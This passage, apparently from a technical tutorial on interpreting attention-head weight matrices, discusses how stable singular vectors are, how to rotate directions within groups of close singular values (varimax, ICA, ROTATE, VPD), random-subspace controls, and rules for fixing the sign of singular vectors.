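| The trained model has these directions, wherever training happened to stop | Neighbouring checkpoints |
| These directions matter most on this kind of text | Another sample of the text used for weighting |
| This training recipe produces these directions | Models trained from other random seeds |

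Rounding is the easiest to test. PyTorch uses different SVD routines on CPUs and GPUs, so the analyst can run the same decomposition on both and compare the results. Passing this check supports only the claim in the first row. Other seeds are the hardest to test, because separately trained models don't share coordinates and the analyst has to align them before comparing vectors.

If no neighbouring checkpoint is available, the analyst can add simulated noise, but the result depends on how the noise is added. Independent noise of equal size in the entries of the stored $W_V$ and $W_O$ affects their product differently depending on how the product is split between them. Adding the noise to the balanced split instead treats all equivalent versions of the head alike and keeps the rank at 64. The size of the noise should be based on a measurement, such as the typical change between checkpoints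 of a similar model, and the analyst should repeat the test with several random draws.

The next step is to recompute the SVD and make a table of squared cosines between the old vectors and the new ones. Squaring removes the sign. For $\mathrm{diag}(1.01,\,1.00,\,0.5)$ with off-diagonal noise of 0.005, the table for the input directions is approximately

$$\begin{pmatrix}0.85&0.15&0.00\\0.15&0.85&0.00\\0.00&0.00&1.00\end{pmatrix}.$$

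The third vector is individually defined. The first two mix with each other but barely with the third, so they form a group. A block of large numbers along the diagonal, with only small numbers beside it, indicates a stable span. The analyst should check the output directions the same way and confirm each group by computing the principal angles between its old and new spans.

How stable a vector must be depends on how precise the claim needs to be. One reasonable rule is to accept a single vector if it turns by less than 10 degrees in nearly all the trials, and otherwise to look for the smallest run of neighbouring ranks whose largest principal angle stays below the same limit. The threshold is a convention, so the analyst should choose it before reading any word lists. Otherwise, the analyst might keep an unstable vector because its words look good, or merge two vectors because their lists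 seem related.

An evenly spaced spectrum may have no natural groups. In the illustration, noise that mixes rank 40 with rank 41 also mixes 41 with 42, and so on to the bottom of the list. Joining every pair that mixes would put more than 20 directions into one group, although rank 40 hardly mixes with rank 60. A boundary anywhere in that range would separate vectors that mix with each other. Reporting how far each vector spreads (for example, that most of its weight stays within three ranks on either side) and treating only the larger span as well defined is more accurate.

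For a head with clear groups, an analyst might report that ranks 1 and 2 are individually defined, that ranks 3 to 5 form a group whose span turns by at most 6 degrees between neighbouring checkpoints, and that ranks beyond 30 have no stable divisions. Word lists for ranks 1 and 2 then describe directions that the matrix determines up to sign. For ranks 3 to 5, the analyst can make claims about the three-dimensional span, but needs a further rule to choose separate directions within it.

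## Choosing directions within a group of close singular values

An analyst who finds a group of close singular values doesn't have to choose individual directions within it. Let the columns of $U$ and $V$ now be the output and input directions of the group's $k$ members, and let $R$ be any $k$ by $k$ orthogonal matrix. Since $(VR)(VR)^\top=VV^\top$, the projection onto the input span is the same in every basis, and so is the projection onto the output span. The analyst can therefore measure how much of an input lies in the input span, or delete the whole span and record the effect on the model.

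An analyst can also make a single word list for the whole group by ranking each token $t$ by the length $\|U^\top w_t\|$, where $w_t$ is the token's unembedding vector. This length is the highest score that any unit vector in the output span can give the token. If the leading tokens fall into clusters within the span, the analyst can name the clusters without claiming that each has its own singular vector.

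Huang and Hahn (2025), in *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning*, interpret whole subspaces, but of a model's activations rather than its weights. At one layer, they linked one 64-dimensional subspace to repetition in the context, another to the previous token, and a 32-dimensional subspace to position. They reached no clear conclusion about two other 32-dimensional subspaces. They suspected that an imperfect split had left two kinds of information mixed in one subspace. The same could happen to an analyst who draws the boundaries of a group of singular values badly.

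To claim that a head handles dates and places along separate directions, however, an analyst needs a particular $R$.

### Rotating with a retained core

Let $\Sigma$ be the diagonal matrix of the group's singular values. The group's share of the weight matrix is

$$U\Sigma V^\top=(UR)\,(R^\top\Sigma R)\,(VR)^\top ,$$

and this holds exactly for every $R$, even if the singular values differ. The small matrix in the middle is the core. Its entry in row $i$ and column $j$ gives the strength with which the new input direction $j$ drives the new output direction $i$.

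When the singular values are exactly equal, the core is a multiple of the identity, so each input direction maps only to its own output direction. When they are nearly equal, an analyst can replace the core with $sI$ for some $s$. The error is $U(\Sigma-sI)V^\top$, whose largest singular value is the largest of the differences $|\sigma_i-s|$. This value is smallest when $s$ is midway between the group's highest and lowest singular values, where it equals half their difference.

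Take a group of two with singular values 2.1 and 1.9, and suppose that four tokens have these scores on the two output directions:

| Token | Score on $u_1$ | Score on $u_2$ | Score on $(u_1+u_2)/\sqrt2$ | Score on $(u_1-u_2)/\sqrt2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June | 3 | 3 | 4.24 | 0 |
| Monday | 2 | 2 | 2.83 | 0 |
| Paris | 3 | −3 | 0 | 4.24 |
| Rome | 2 | −2 | 0 | 2.83 |

The original vectors give "dates and places together" and "dates as opposed to places", while the new ones separate the two themes. The matching $R$ and core are

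$$R=\frac1{\sqrt2}\begin{pmatrix}1&1\\1&-1\end{pmatrix},\qquad R^\top\Sigma R=\begin{pmatrix}2.0&0.1\\0.1&2.0\end{pmatrix}.$$

One unit of input along the new first direction produces 2.0 units of dates and 0.1 units of places. Replacing the core with $2I$ introduces an error of 0.1 by ignoring the places output. If the singular values had been 3 and 1, the core would have had diagonal entries of 2 and off-diagonal entries of 1, which would be too large to ignore.

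In the earlier example of an evenly spaced spectrum, half the spread of the singular values at ranks 3 to 5 is less than 5% of their midpoint. For ranks 40 to 64, which had no natural divisions, it is about 49%. An analyst who rotates a group that wide should always report the core.

The same $R$ acts on both sides here. *Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference* (Rohe and Zeng, 2020) uses a more general form with separate rotations, $(UR_1)(R_1^\top\Sigma R_2)(VR_2)^\top$. This is also exact, but it generally breaks the pairing between input and output directions. Rotating only the inputs in the example would make each input direction drive both outputs about equally. Separate rotations can make both sides easier to read, but the analyst then has to explain a dense middle matrix, $R_1^\top\Sigma R_2$.

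### Varimax and heavy-tailed loadings

Varimax, a method that psychologists have used since the 1950s, looks for a rotation that gives each direction a few large scores and many small ones. It works on a table $L$ of scores, or loadings, with $n$ rows and one column per direction. For a group of singular vectors, the rows could be tokens, as in the example. Varimax maximizes

$$\sum_{\ell=1}^{k}\left[\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(LR)_{i\ell}^4-\Big(\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^{n}(LR)_{i\ell}^2\Big)^2\right].$$

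In the example, the rotation raises the sum of the fourth powers of the scores from 388 to 776. The sum of squares in each column stays at 26, so the second term doesn't change.

If the columns of $L$ are perpendicular unit vectors, the second term is the same for every $R$, which allows a simple algorithm. It starts from some rotation $R$, cubes every entry of $LR$, multiplies the result by $L^\top$ on the left, and computes the SVD of this $k$ by $k$ matrix. The product of the SVD's two orthogonal factors is the next $R$. No step lowers the criterion, but the search can stop at a local maximum. Repeating it from several random rotations reduces this risk. *Optimal vintage factor analysis with deflation varimax* (2023) instead finds the new axes one at a time.

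Statisticians long doubted that such a rotation could mean anything, because all rotations fit the data equally well if the underlying factors are Gaussian. Rohe and Zeng respond that, by Maxwell's theorem, the Gaussian is the only distribution of independent variables that stays the same under every rotation. If the factors are independent and not Gaussian, the data therefore contain information about the original axes.

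A short calculation shows how varimax finds them. Suppose that two independent factors each have mean zero, variance one and kurtosis $\kappa$. Kurtosis is the average fourth power of a variable's distance from its mean, divided by its squared variance. It is 3 for a Gaussian and higher for most distributions with heavy tails. A direction at angle $\theta$ between the factors has kurtosis

$$\kappa-2(\kappa-3)\cos^2\theta\,\sin^2\theta .$$

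A factor that is zero on nine rows in ten, and 1 or −1 with equal probability on the rest, has a kurtosis of 10. Mixing two such factors at 45 degrees lowers the kurtosis to 6.5, so the varimax criterion is highest at the original axes. If the kurtosis $\kappa$ is 3, the criterion is the same at every angle. If $\kappa$ is below 3, the criterion is highest at 45 degrees, and varimax returns an equal mixture of the two factors.

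Rohe and Zeng prove the general version for factors that are independent, equally scaled and leptokurtic, meaning their kurtosis is above 3. They also show that any non-constant variable that is zero more than five-sixths of the time is leptokurtic. Following the old advice to look for sparse factors was therefore an indirect way to check the condition that varimax needs. Han (2022), in *Discussion of "Vintage Factor Analysis with Varimax Performs Statistical Inference"*, studies when varimax fails as the kurtosis approaches the Gaussian value or the number of factors grows.

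The analyst can check the condition by plotting the rows of $L$ for each pair of directions. If the points form a few straight streaks through the origin, preferred axes probably exist, and a good rotation aligns the streaks with the axes. Louis Thurstone, the psychologist who proposed this check, warned that if the points form a round cloud, one is left unconvinced "no matter where the axes are drawn". Rohe and Zeng found streaks in a table of 300,000 *New York Times* articles and 102,660 words.

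The assumptions that themes are independent and that rows are meaningful both need care when $L$ comes from network weights. Themes in a vocabulary aren't independent, since a word's score for months partly predicts its score for weekdays. Running varimax on the raw entries of $V$ would look for directions that use few coordinates of the residual stream, but those coordinates have no special meaning because the residual stream has no privileged basis.

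Even when the assumptions hold, varimax determines the axes only up to sign and order, which leaves 48 equally good answers for a group of three. The analyst can no longer order the directions by singular value, but can sort them by kurtosis or by the diagonal entries of the core.

Fourth powers also make varimax sensitive to outliers. A direction that gives a nonzero score to only one of 50,000 tokens has a kurtosis of about 50,000, while one that scores 100 related tokens equally and the rest zero has a kurtosis of about 500. Rohe and Zeng discarded 12 of their 50 principal components because a few articles dominated them. An alternative is to minimize the sum of the absolute values of the loadings. This also favours sparse columns and doesn't determine their sign or order, but one extreme entry has much less influence. In outline, the algorithm sets the small loadings to zero, finds the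 rotation that brings $L$ closest to the result, and repeats.

### Independent component analysis on activations

Independent component analysis (ICA) applies the same idea to the inputs a model receives. It first whitens the data, which gives every direction a variance of one, and then looks for the rotation that makes the coordinates as non-Gaussian as possible. FastICA, the usual algorithm, starts from a random rotation, updates each axis with a formula averaged over all the data, makes the axes perpendicular again, and repeats until the axes stop changing.

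Whitening generally stretches the space, so the components ICA finds aren't perpendicular in the original coordinates. An SVD weighted by activations avoids this problem. If the analyst subtracts the mean activation first, its coefficients $r_i^\top x$ are already whitened, and ICA only has to supply the rotation $R$ within a group. The result is meaningful if the head's inputs vary along independent, non-Gaussian directions. If two components are Gaussian, ICA can't determine their directions within the plane they span. It never determines the components' signs or order.

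*ICA Lens* (Liu and Han, 2026) applied ICA to whole layers of GPT-2 Small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3.5 2B, using a million activations per layer. The components were much less Gaussian than random directions, and also less Gaussian than the directions of public sparse autoencoders (SAEs), which learn large dictionaries of directions from activations. Human annotators found readable patterns in many components, including word forms, phrase templates and long-range repetition.

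On the raw activations of GPT-2 Small, FastICA met the strict convergence test in only 2 of 12 layers. Liu and Han got 10 layers to pass by scaling every activation to the same length and loosening the test to accept a layer once 95% of its components had stopped changing. An analyst should set aside any component that is still changing, because the data haven't determined its direction.

### Kurtosis in vocabulary space

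Avrahamy, Gur-Arieh and Geva (2026) use kurtosis without any activations in *Disentangling MLP Neuron Weights in Vocabulary Space*. Their method, ROTATE, splits the weight vector of a single MLP neuron into "vocabulary channels", each meant to represent one concept. They chose the criterion after comparing neurons known to encode a single concept with random neurons from the same layers. The median single-concept neuron had a higher kurtosis across its token scores than 90% of the random neurons in Llama-2-7B and 95% in OLMo-7B.

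For a neuron with weight vector $w$, ROTATE looks for a vector $v=Rw$ that minimizes

$$-\lambda\log\big(1+\mathrm{Kurt}(z)\big)+1-\cos(v,w),$$

where $z$ holds the token scores of $v$ and $\mathrm{Kurt}$ is the kurtosis minus 3. The cosine term keeps $v$ near the neuron. The matrix $R=I-2hh^\top/\|h\|^2$ is a reflection, which gradient descent adjusts through the vector $h$. After finding a channel, ROTATE masks the tokens with the most extreme scores and starts again, up to 50 times. Without masking, repeated runs kept finding nearly the same channel. Avrahamy and colleagues also had to mask "glitch tokens", barely trained tokens with extreme vectors, because the search kept converging on them.

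ROTATE searches the whole residual stream near $w$, because a reflection can turn $w$ into any other vector of the same length. An analyst rotating a group of singular vectors would instead have to stay inside their $k$-dimensional span and keep inputs paired with outputs. Avrahamy and colleagues show what a kurtosis criterion can find, but they don't test it on singular subspaces.

The tests covered 100 neurons from each of two layers in Gemma-2-2B and Llama-3.1-8B. In the faithfulness test, a language model wrote sentences that matched a channel's description and sentences that didn't. The channel passed if the matching sentences activated the neuron significantly more than the others. In the completeness test, another model was given a text that activated the neuron and had to pick the right channel description out of five.

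| Method | Faithfulness | Completeness |
|---|---|---|
| ROTATE | 46–71% | 49–60% |
| SAE features closest to the neuron | 33–49% | 36–49% |
| FastICA on similar token vectors (Gemma only) | 25% | 18% |
| Random baseline | 17–25% | 20% |

The channels were also repeatable, with an average cosine of 0.9 between matched channels across four random starts. This rules out an erratic search, but a strong cluster of token vectors near $w$ could attract every run whether or not the neuron uses it.

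Avrahamy and colleagues also checked where the channels' top tokens rank in the neuron's own token list. About 97% fell outside the top 200, and the median rank was 122,302 out of 256,000. They conclude that ROTATE reveals tokens missing from the top of that list. However, tokens drawn at random would have a median rank of about 128,000, so this check doesn't show that the tokens came from the neuron.

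The behavioural tests are better evidence, but their random baseline uses channels from other neurons. ROTATE's channels have an advantage over this baseline because the cosine term keeps them close to $w$, and inputs that excite a direction near $w$ tend to excite the neuron too. Random directions with the same cosine to $w$ would be a fairer comparison. Avrahamy and colleagues also do not report running the search on random weight vectors, which would show how much kurtosis it can produce without any learned structure.

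### Letting ablations choose the components

Rotating the directions within a singular subspace keeps them perpendicular, at least in whitened coordinates. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey, 2026) drops the requirement that directions be perpendicular. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), writes each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces $u_cv_c^\top$, which may outnumber the matrix's rows and columns, plus a small remainder. It trains the pieces so that each input needs as few of them as possible.

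A second network predicts how important each piece is for each token, from 0 to 1. VPD then weakens the less important pieces in many combinations and penalizes any resulting change in the model's output. Some combinations are random, and others are chosen by gradient ascent to make that change as large as possible. Another penalty discourages pieces from being active too often.

In the dates and places example, ablation can distinguish between choices of directions even when the singular values are equal. Suppose that both singular values are 2 and that every input lies along either the dates direction or the places direction. If the pieces follow these directions, deleting the places piece has no effect on the output for a date. If the pieces are rotated by 45 degrees, the output for a date depends on both. Deleting either one halves the output's dates component and adds a places component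 equal to what remains. Ablation therefore favors the unrotated pieces. If inputs were spread evenly in all directions of the plane, ablation would favor no choice, just as varimax favors no rotation when the factors are Gaussian.

Braun and colleagues used VPD to decompose a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. About 10,000 pieces remained in use, and an average token needed 205 of them. Many pieces had clear roles, such as responding to the word "it" or to opening brackets. Giving VPD up to four times as many pieces didn't increase the number it used, whereas the activation-based methods they compared it with split their features further when given more capacity. Most query and key pieces in the attention layer they studied were spread over several heads, so an SVD of one head's QK matrix can't recover such a piece whole.

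Together, the pieces reproduce the model well, with a loss of 2.72 compared with the original 2.71. Keeping only the pieces with nonzero importance raises the loss to 2.94. A later version of *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (2026) reports that VPD reconstructs the MLP layers with similar accuracy under three evaluation procedures, although methods trained for a particular procedure can outperform it under that procedure.

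Robustness to adversarially chosen ablations is weaker. The divergence from the original model's predictions was 0.83 after 20 steps of adversarial search and 25.3 after 160 steps. A small, readable explanation can also be misleading. In one case, six pieces were enough to predict "her" after "The princess lost" with a probability of 0.895, compared with 0.586 for the full model, but adversarially ablating the pieces labelled unimportant cut the probability of "her" to less than 0.0005.

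VPD also leaves the sign and scale of $u_c$ and $v_c$ arbitrary, because multiplying one by a nonzero number and dividing the other by it doesn't change the piece. If two pieces are always needed together, ablation can't separate them, so any invertible mixture of the two works equally well, which is more freedom than a rotation allows. Such pieces belong in a larger component, but Braun and colleagues say they didn't tune their grouping method carefully. They also lack a principled measure of how simple a component is, so the decomposition depends partly on the penalties they chose.

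### Running the same search on random subspaces

A search for interpretable-looking directions will find some in almost any subspace, and this is the main way this step goes wrong. Suppose all token vectors have length one and an analyst takes a random $k$-dimensional subspace of a residual stream of width $d$. Unrelated tokens' scores along a fixed random direction have a standard deviation of about $1/\sqrt d$. But the analyst can pick any token and choose an axis along its projection onto the subspace. The token's score is then about $\sqrt{k/d}$, or $\sqrt k$ standard deviations above average.

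For $k=3$, this is 1.7 standard deviations. For $k=20$ it is 4.5, slightly above the typical maximum of 50,000 scores on a random direction. For $k=64$, the whole output space of a GPT-2 medium head, it is 8. Related words also score higher. At $k=64$, a token whose vector has a cosine of 0.5 with the chosen one scores about 4 standard deviations above the mean. A large group can therefore produce a coherent list about nearly any topic, even if training had no part in it.

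As a control, the analyst runs the same search on random subspaces of equal dimension. Each run draws $k$ random perpendicular unit vectors and applies the same criterion with the same number of restarts, and the analyst repeats this perhaps 99 times. The real group would score higher than all 99 by chance 1% of the time. Anyone who labels the word lists should see the real and random ones mixed, without knowing which are which.

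The control has to include every choice the analyst makes. *Beyond the Vocabulary* (2026), which applies ICA to a model that handles images and text, shows whichever end of each component has the clearer visual interpretation. That is reasonable for display, but it is also a small search over two options, so random components would need the same selection.

A random subspace may be too weak a baseline, because trained weights favour the directions in which activations and token vectors vary most. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of how models represent different languages, therefore compares its subspaces with both random ones and high-variance directions found without language labels. *Cheap and Powerful Tests for Supervised Subspaces* (2026) checks that an interpretable axis does not appear with random word embeddings or among the ordinary principal components. For an attention head, comparing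 the group with random subspaces of the head's own output space would test whether the group differs from the rest of the head.

Random rotations of the same group can be used to test the narrower question of whether a particular set of directions is special. *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations* (2026) applies this test to a model's existing coordinates by gradually rotating the activations from their original axes to random ones. But an optimized $R$ will nearly always beat random rotations on the criterion it was optimized for, so the analyst should choose $R$ on one part of the data and test it on another. With ICA, the two parts should come from separate documents.

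An analyst can also use the pairing of inputs and outputs as a test. They choose $R$ from the input side alone, apply it to the output directions, and have raters label the resulting word lists alongside lists from random rotations of the same outputs. If raters find the lists from the chosen $R$ clearly more coherent, the search for $R$ alone can't explain the result, because it never used the output lists.

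## Fixing and reading the sign

Whether a direction comes from the SVD itself or from a rotation within a group, its sign is still undetermined. The sign matters for word lists because negating a vector negates every token's score, which swaps the lists of highest-scoring and lowest-scoring tokens.

### Joint flips and single flips

Reversing both vectors of a pair leaves their term unchanged:

$$\sigma_i(-u_i)(-v_i)^\top=\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top .$$

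The analyst can choose the sign of each pair separately, so a matrix with $r$ distinct nonzero singular values has $2^r$ equally valid SVDs. An OV matrix of GPT-2 medium, with 64 nonzero singular values, has about $1.8\times10^{19}$. If the analyst has rotated a group of pairs, reversing pair $j$ also flips the signs of the off-diagonal entries in row $j$ and column $j$ of the core.

The signs a program returns depend on details of its arithmetic. Bro, Acar and Kolda (2007), in *Resolving the Sign Ambiguity in the Singular Value Decomposition*, decomposed one small matrix with two MATLAB functions and got opposite signs for the first three pairs of singular vectors. They also decomposed a table of alcohol consumption, life expectancy and heart disease in ten countries. Every entry of the first right singular vector came out negative, even though all the numbers in the table are positive.

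Reversing only one vector of a pair is an error, because it negates the term $\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$ and so subtracts $2\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$ from the matrix. Code that applies a sign rule to the input and output vectors separately can easily make this error. Suppose a term reads fire and writes words about fire, with ice at the opposite end of both vectors. After a single flip, the analyst would report that the head reads fire and writes ice. Multiplying the signed vectors and singular values back together and comparing the result with the original matrix catches the mistake.

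### The sign that the matrix does determine

A joint flip leaves the dot product $u_i^\top v_i$ unchanged, because the two minus signs cancel. In an OV matrix, the term that reads $v_i$ writes $\sigma_iu_i$, whose component along $v_i$ is $\sigma_i(u_i^\top v_i)$. The term therefore reinforces what it reads if the dot product is positive, reverses it if the dot product is negative, and writes in a nearly orthogonal direction if the dot product is near zero.

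The singular values of $\mathrm{diag}(2,-1)$ are 2 and 1, because singular values can't be negative. For the second pair, choosing $v_2=(0,1)$ gives $u_2=(0,-1)$, and choosing $v_2=(0,-1)$ gives $u_2=(0,1)$. Either way, $u_2^\top v_2=-1$. The eigenvalues are 2 and −1. Reversing an eigenvector doesn't change the sign of its eigenvalue, because $Mw=\lambda w$ implies $M(-w)=\lambda(-w)$. In the SVD, the minus sign appears only in the relation between $u_2$ and $v_2$, so an analyst couldn't tell $\mathrm{diag}(2,-1)$ from $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$ by the singular values alone.

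When the matrix isn't symmetric, the dot product can be anything from −1 to 1. The first matrix decomposed above, with singular values 10 and 5, has dot products of 0.6 and −0.6. Weighting them by the singular values gives $10\times0.6-5\times0.6=3$, which is the trace of the matrix and therefore the sum of its eigenvalues. This holds for every square matrix:

$$\sum_i\sigma_i\,u_i^\top v_i=\mathrm{tr}(M)=\sum_i\lambda_i .$$

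The weighted dot products thus show how much each term contributes to the sum of the eigenvalues.

Heads that suppress copying are good candidates for negative dot products. *Tracing Facts or just Copies?* studies heads that help GPT-2 and Pythia-6.9B give a true answer after a prompt has stated a false one. When the prompt stated the true answer instead, multiplying the relevant attention weights in the same heads by ten made both models repeat it less often, under 70% of the time. The heads therefore seem to suppress whatever the prompt has just stated, true or false. Computing $u_i^\top v_i$ would show whether particular terms of their OV matrices do this by writing the reverse of what they read.

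A dot product near zero between paired left and right singular vectors doesn't rule out copying, because a model may represent the same word along different directions in early and late layers. In 1,024 dimensions, the dot product of two unrelated unit vectors has a standard deviation of about 0.03, so a value must be well above that in magnitude to count as large. When singular values are tied, the individual dot products depend on the choice of singular vectors, and only their sum over the tied group is invariant. For example, in $\mathrm{diag}(2,-2)$, the coordinate axes give dot products of 1 and −1, but axes rotated by 45 degrees give 0 and 0.

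In a QK matrix, the $i$-th singular term raises the attention score when $u_i^\top x_{\text{query}}$ and $v_i^\top x_{\text{key}}$ have the same sign. Each pair of singular vectors therefore describes two matches, one between the positive directions and one between the negative directions. Flipping the signs of both vectors only swaps which match is labeled positive.

### Rules for choosing an end

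A simple rule fixes the sign of a singular vector by making its entry with the largest absolute value positive. *sklearn.utils.extmath.randomized svd*, a documentation page for the Python machine-learning library scikit-learn, describes this rule for left singular vectors. Kossaifi, Hashemizadeh and Meyer borrowed the code for another library, TensorLy. Their version adjusts the signs of $u_i$ and $v_i$ together and lets the user choose which vector the rule is applied to.

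The rule gives repeatable results on identical input, but slight noise can flip the sign it chooses. In the vector $(0.70,\,-0.71,\,0.08)$, the entry largest in magnitude is −0.71, so the rule returns $(-0.70,\,0.71,\,-0.08)$. If noise changes the vector to $(0.71,\,-0.70,\,0.08)$, less than one degree away, the entry largest in magnitude is positive. The rule then leaves the vector unchanged, and the two returned vectors point in almost opposite directions.

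This can happen in high dimensions too. If the 1,024 entries of a vector follow a bell curve, turning it by 5 degrees in a random direction reverses the sign the rule gives roughly 7% of the time. The sign also depends on the coordinates of the residual stream, since rotating the stream changes which entry is largest.

Bro and colleagues call such rules ad hoc and propose pointing each vector the same way as most of the data. Their algorithm treats the columns $x_j$ of the matrix as data for $u_k$ and the rows $y_i$ as data for $v_k$:

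1. Take the dot product of $u_k$ with every column, square it while keeping its sign, and add up the results to get $S_{\text{left}}=\sum_j\mathrm{sign}(u_k^\top x_j)\,(u_k^\top x_j)^2$.
2. Do the same with $v_k$ and every row to get $S_{\text{right}}$.
3. If both totals are negative, reverse both vectors. If the totals have different signs, follow the one with the larger absolute value.

rwig's *Truncated SVD*, a page for an R package that offers both rules, uses a small matrix on which they disagree:

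$$\begin{pmatrix}1&3\\2&-4\end{pmatrix},\qquad u_1=(-0.526,\,0.851),\qquad v_1=(0.230,\,-0.973).$$

The largest entry of $u_1$ is positive, so the scikit-learn rule keeps the pair unchanged. The same rule based on $v_1$ would reverse it. The algorithm of Bro and colleagues uses the dot products of $u_1$ with the columns, which are 1.18 and −4.98, so $S_{\text{left}}=-23.4$. It also uses the dot products of $v_1$ with the rows, which are −2.69 and 4.35, so $S_{\text{right}}=11.7$. The left total is larger in absolute value and negative, so the algorithm reverses the pair.

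Bro and colleagues tested their rule on 265 photographs of faces by decomposing random samples of 200. Some components looked like photographic negatives in some runs but not in others when the rule wasn't used, and kept the same sign in every run when it was.

But the columns of a weight matrix aren't observations. Since $u_k^\top x_j$ equals $\sigma_k$ times entry $j$ of $v_k$, the sign of the left total depends only on whether the positive or the negative entries of $v_k$ have the larger sum of squares. When the entries are spread over 1,024 coordinates, the two sums are usually almost equal, and Bro and colleagues warn that the sign is then arbitrary.

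Activations are better data for weights. An analyst can run the model on some text, collect the vectors $x$ that the head reads, and compute the balance

$$b_i=\frac{\sum_x\mathrm{sign}(v_i^\top x)\,(v_i^\top x)^2}{\sum_x(v_i^\top x)^2}.$$

$b_i$ is 1 if all the inputs lie on the positive side, −1 if they all lie on the negative side, and 0 if the two sides contribute equally. Projecting the outputs onto $u_i$ gives the same sign as projecting the inputs onto $v_i$, because $u_i^\top Mx=\sigma_iv_i^\top x$. If $b_i$ is negative, the rule reverses the signs of both $u_i$ and $v_i$.

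Other activation rules make the mean or the skewness of $v_i^\top x$ positive. They can give different signs when the residual stream has a large constant part. Suppose a feature adds 1 to $v_i^\top x$ on 10% of tokens, while the constant part subtracts 0.5 on every token. The values are then 0.5 on 10% of tokens and −0.5 on the rest. The mean is −0.4 and the balance is −0.8, so making either one positive would flip the vector to point away from the feature. The skewness is already positive, at 2.67, so the skewness rule would keep the vector pointing towards the feature. Skewness is therefore the better guide to a feature that is usually absent, but a few extreme tokens can dominate it, and it cannot determine the sign if the distribution is symmetric.

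The *svd_flip* function in Dask, a Python library for large datasets, puts all the singular vectors in the same arbitrary half-space, so that each has a positive dot product with a fixed reference vector. The all-ones vector would be a bad reference for centred weights, because their singular vectors with nonzero singular values are perpendicular to it, so rounding error would determine the signs of those vectors.

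### Why every rule jumps somewhere

No rule that looks only at the matrix can avoid such reversals. Let $R_\theta$ be the rotation by an angle $\theta$, and consider

$$M(\theta)=R_\theta\begin{pmatrix}2&0\\0&1\end{pmatrix}R_\theta^\top .$$

The singular values are 2 and 1 at every angle, so they never tie, and the leading input direction is always $(\cos\theta,\,\sin\theta)$ or its reverse. Suppose a rule returns $(1,0)$ at $\theta=0$ and changes continuously. It can't switch to the reversed vector along the way, because that would be a jump of length 2, so it must return $(-1,0)$ at 180 degrees. But $R_\theta$ is then $-I$, and the two minus signs cancel, so $M$ is again $\mathrm{diag}(2,1)$, for which the rule returned $(1,0)$. The same contradiction arises if the rule starts from $(-1,0)$.

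Sign rules differ only in the angle at which they flip the vector's sign. The largest-entry rule flips it at 135 degrees, where the vector is $(-0.71,\,0.71)$, and a half-space rule with reference vector $(1,0)$ flips it at 90 degrees. PyTorch's warning that singular vectors aren't continuous functions of the matrix therefore holds even when the gaps between singular values are large.

Activations add information but don't remove the problem. If the inputs rotate along with the matrix, every $v_i^\top x$ stays the same and the balance rule never jumps, but after 180 degrees the matrix is back where it started and every input is reversed. If the inputs stay fixed while the weights change, the balance ends at minus its starting value, so it must cross zero on the way, and the rule jumps at that crossing.

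*Equivariant Frames and the Impossibility of Continuous Canonicalization* (Dym, Lawrence and Siegel, 2024) studies this obstacle for more general symmetries. It proposes averaging the results over several representatives, with weights that vary continuously. For a singular vector, an analyst could give $v_i$ the weight $(1+b_i)/2$ and $-v_i$ the weight $(1-b_i)/2$. Reversing the vector also swaps the weights, so the average doesn't depend on which sign the software returned. When $b_i$ is near zero, the two signs get about equal weight, and the analyst should show both word lists.

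Another option is to use methods that don't require choosing a sign. In *Sign and Basis Invariant Networks for Spectral Graph Representation Learning*, Lim, Robinson and colleagues (2022) introduced two neural networks that take eigenvectors as input. SignNet's output doesn't change when an eigenvector changes sign, because the network applies the same function to $v$ and $-v$ and adds the results. BasisNet's output also doesn't depend on the choice of basis when eigenvalues are tied. *Piecewise Constant Spectral Graph Neural Network* (2025) uses the projection $UU^\top$ onto the span of each set of tied eigenvectors. The corresponding quantity for a singular pair is the whole term $\sigma_iu_iv_i^\top$. These methods work well for prediction, but an analyst can't use them to decide which end of a direction to name.

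### Whether both ends mean something

Millidge and Black pointed out that both ends of a singular vector can be meaningful. In head 3 of layer 22 of GPT-2 medium, they found a vector with words about fire at one end and ice at the other. More often, the two ends covered different aspects of one topic, such as hearing and listening. The first vector of a matrix almost always had the most frequent tokens at one end and the least frequent at the other.

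Millidge and Black suggested that opposite ends of a direction suit concepts that rarely occur together, because such concepts seldom interfere. This could explain why fire is paired with ice, but it fits hearing and listening poorly. A text may well involve both, and their contributions along the direction would then partly cancel. Millidge and Black also supposed that the residual stream contains such opposite pairs, but they hadn't tested this.

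One commenter on their post objected that a model may store features as rays, which point one way only. A feature for fire would be absent or present to some degree, but never negative, and the opposite direction would have no meaning. Another commenter suspected that distinguishing positive from negative ends was a "red herring" and recommended decompositions that allow only non-negative numbers. An OV matrix has entries of both signs, so these decompositions would need different input, such as activations with the negative values set to zero.

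The word lists can't show whether any input lies at the ice end. When an input lies at the fire end, the term raises the scores of the fire words and lowers those of the ice words, so the ice list may show only what the head suppresses in texts about fire.

Two features that are rays, meaning that their values are never negative, can also share one singular vector. Suppose that the features have perpendicular unit vectors $a$ and $c$, and that a head writes $w$ when it reads $a$ and $-w$ when it reads $c$. Its OV matrix is $w(a-c)^\top$, with the single input direction $(a-c)/\sqrt2$. The first feature has a positive component along this direction and the second has a negative one, so both signs of a singular vector can be in use even when every feature is a ray.

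Activation data can show whether inputs reach both ends of the direction $v_i$. The analyst computes $v_i^\top x$ for many tokens, subtracts the median so that a constant offset doesn't count as a feature, and looks at the distribution and the texts in its tails.

| Distribution of $v_i^\top x$ around its median | Likely reading |
|---|---|
| One long tail, with related texts | A feature at one end, so the sign should point towards the tail |
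| Two long tails, each with related texts | Content at both ends, so each needs its own label |
| A bell curve with no distinct texts in either tail | No evidence of a separate feature at either end |

A sign rule based on the balance or the skewness may fail in the two-tailed case precisely because both ends matter.

A one-sided ablation would test whether the model uses a given end of a singular direction. Setting $\sigma_i$ to zero removes both ends, but replacing $v_i^\top x$ with its median whenever it falls below the median removes only the ice end. If this worsens predictions on texts about ice but not on texts about fire, the model uses the ice end.

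### How recent papers label singular vectors

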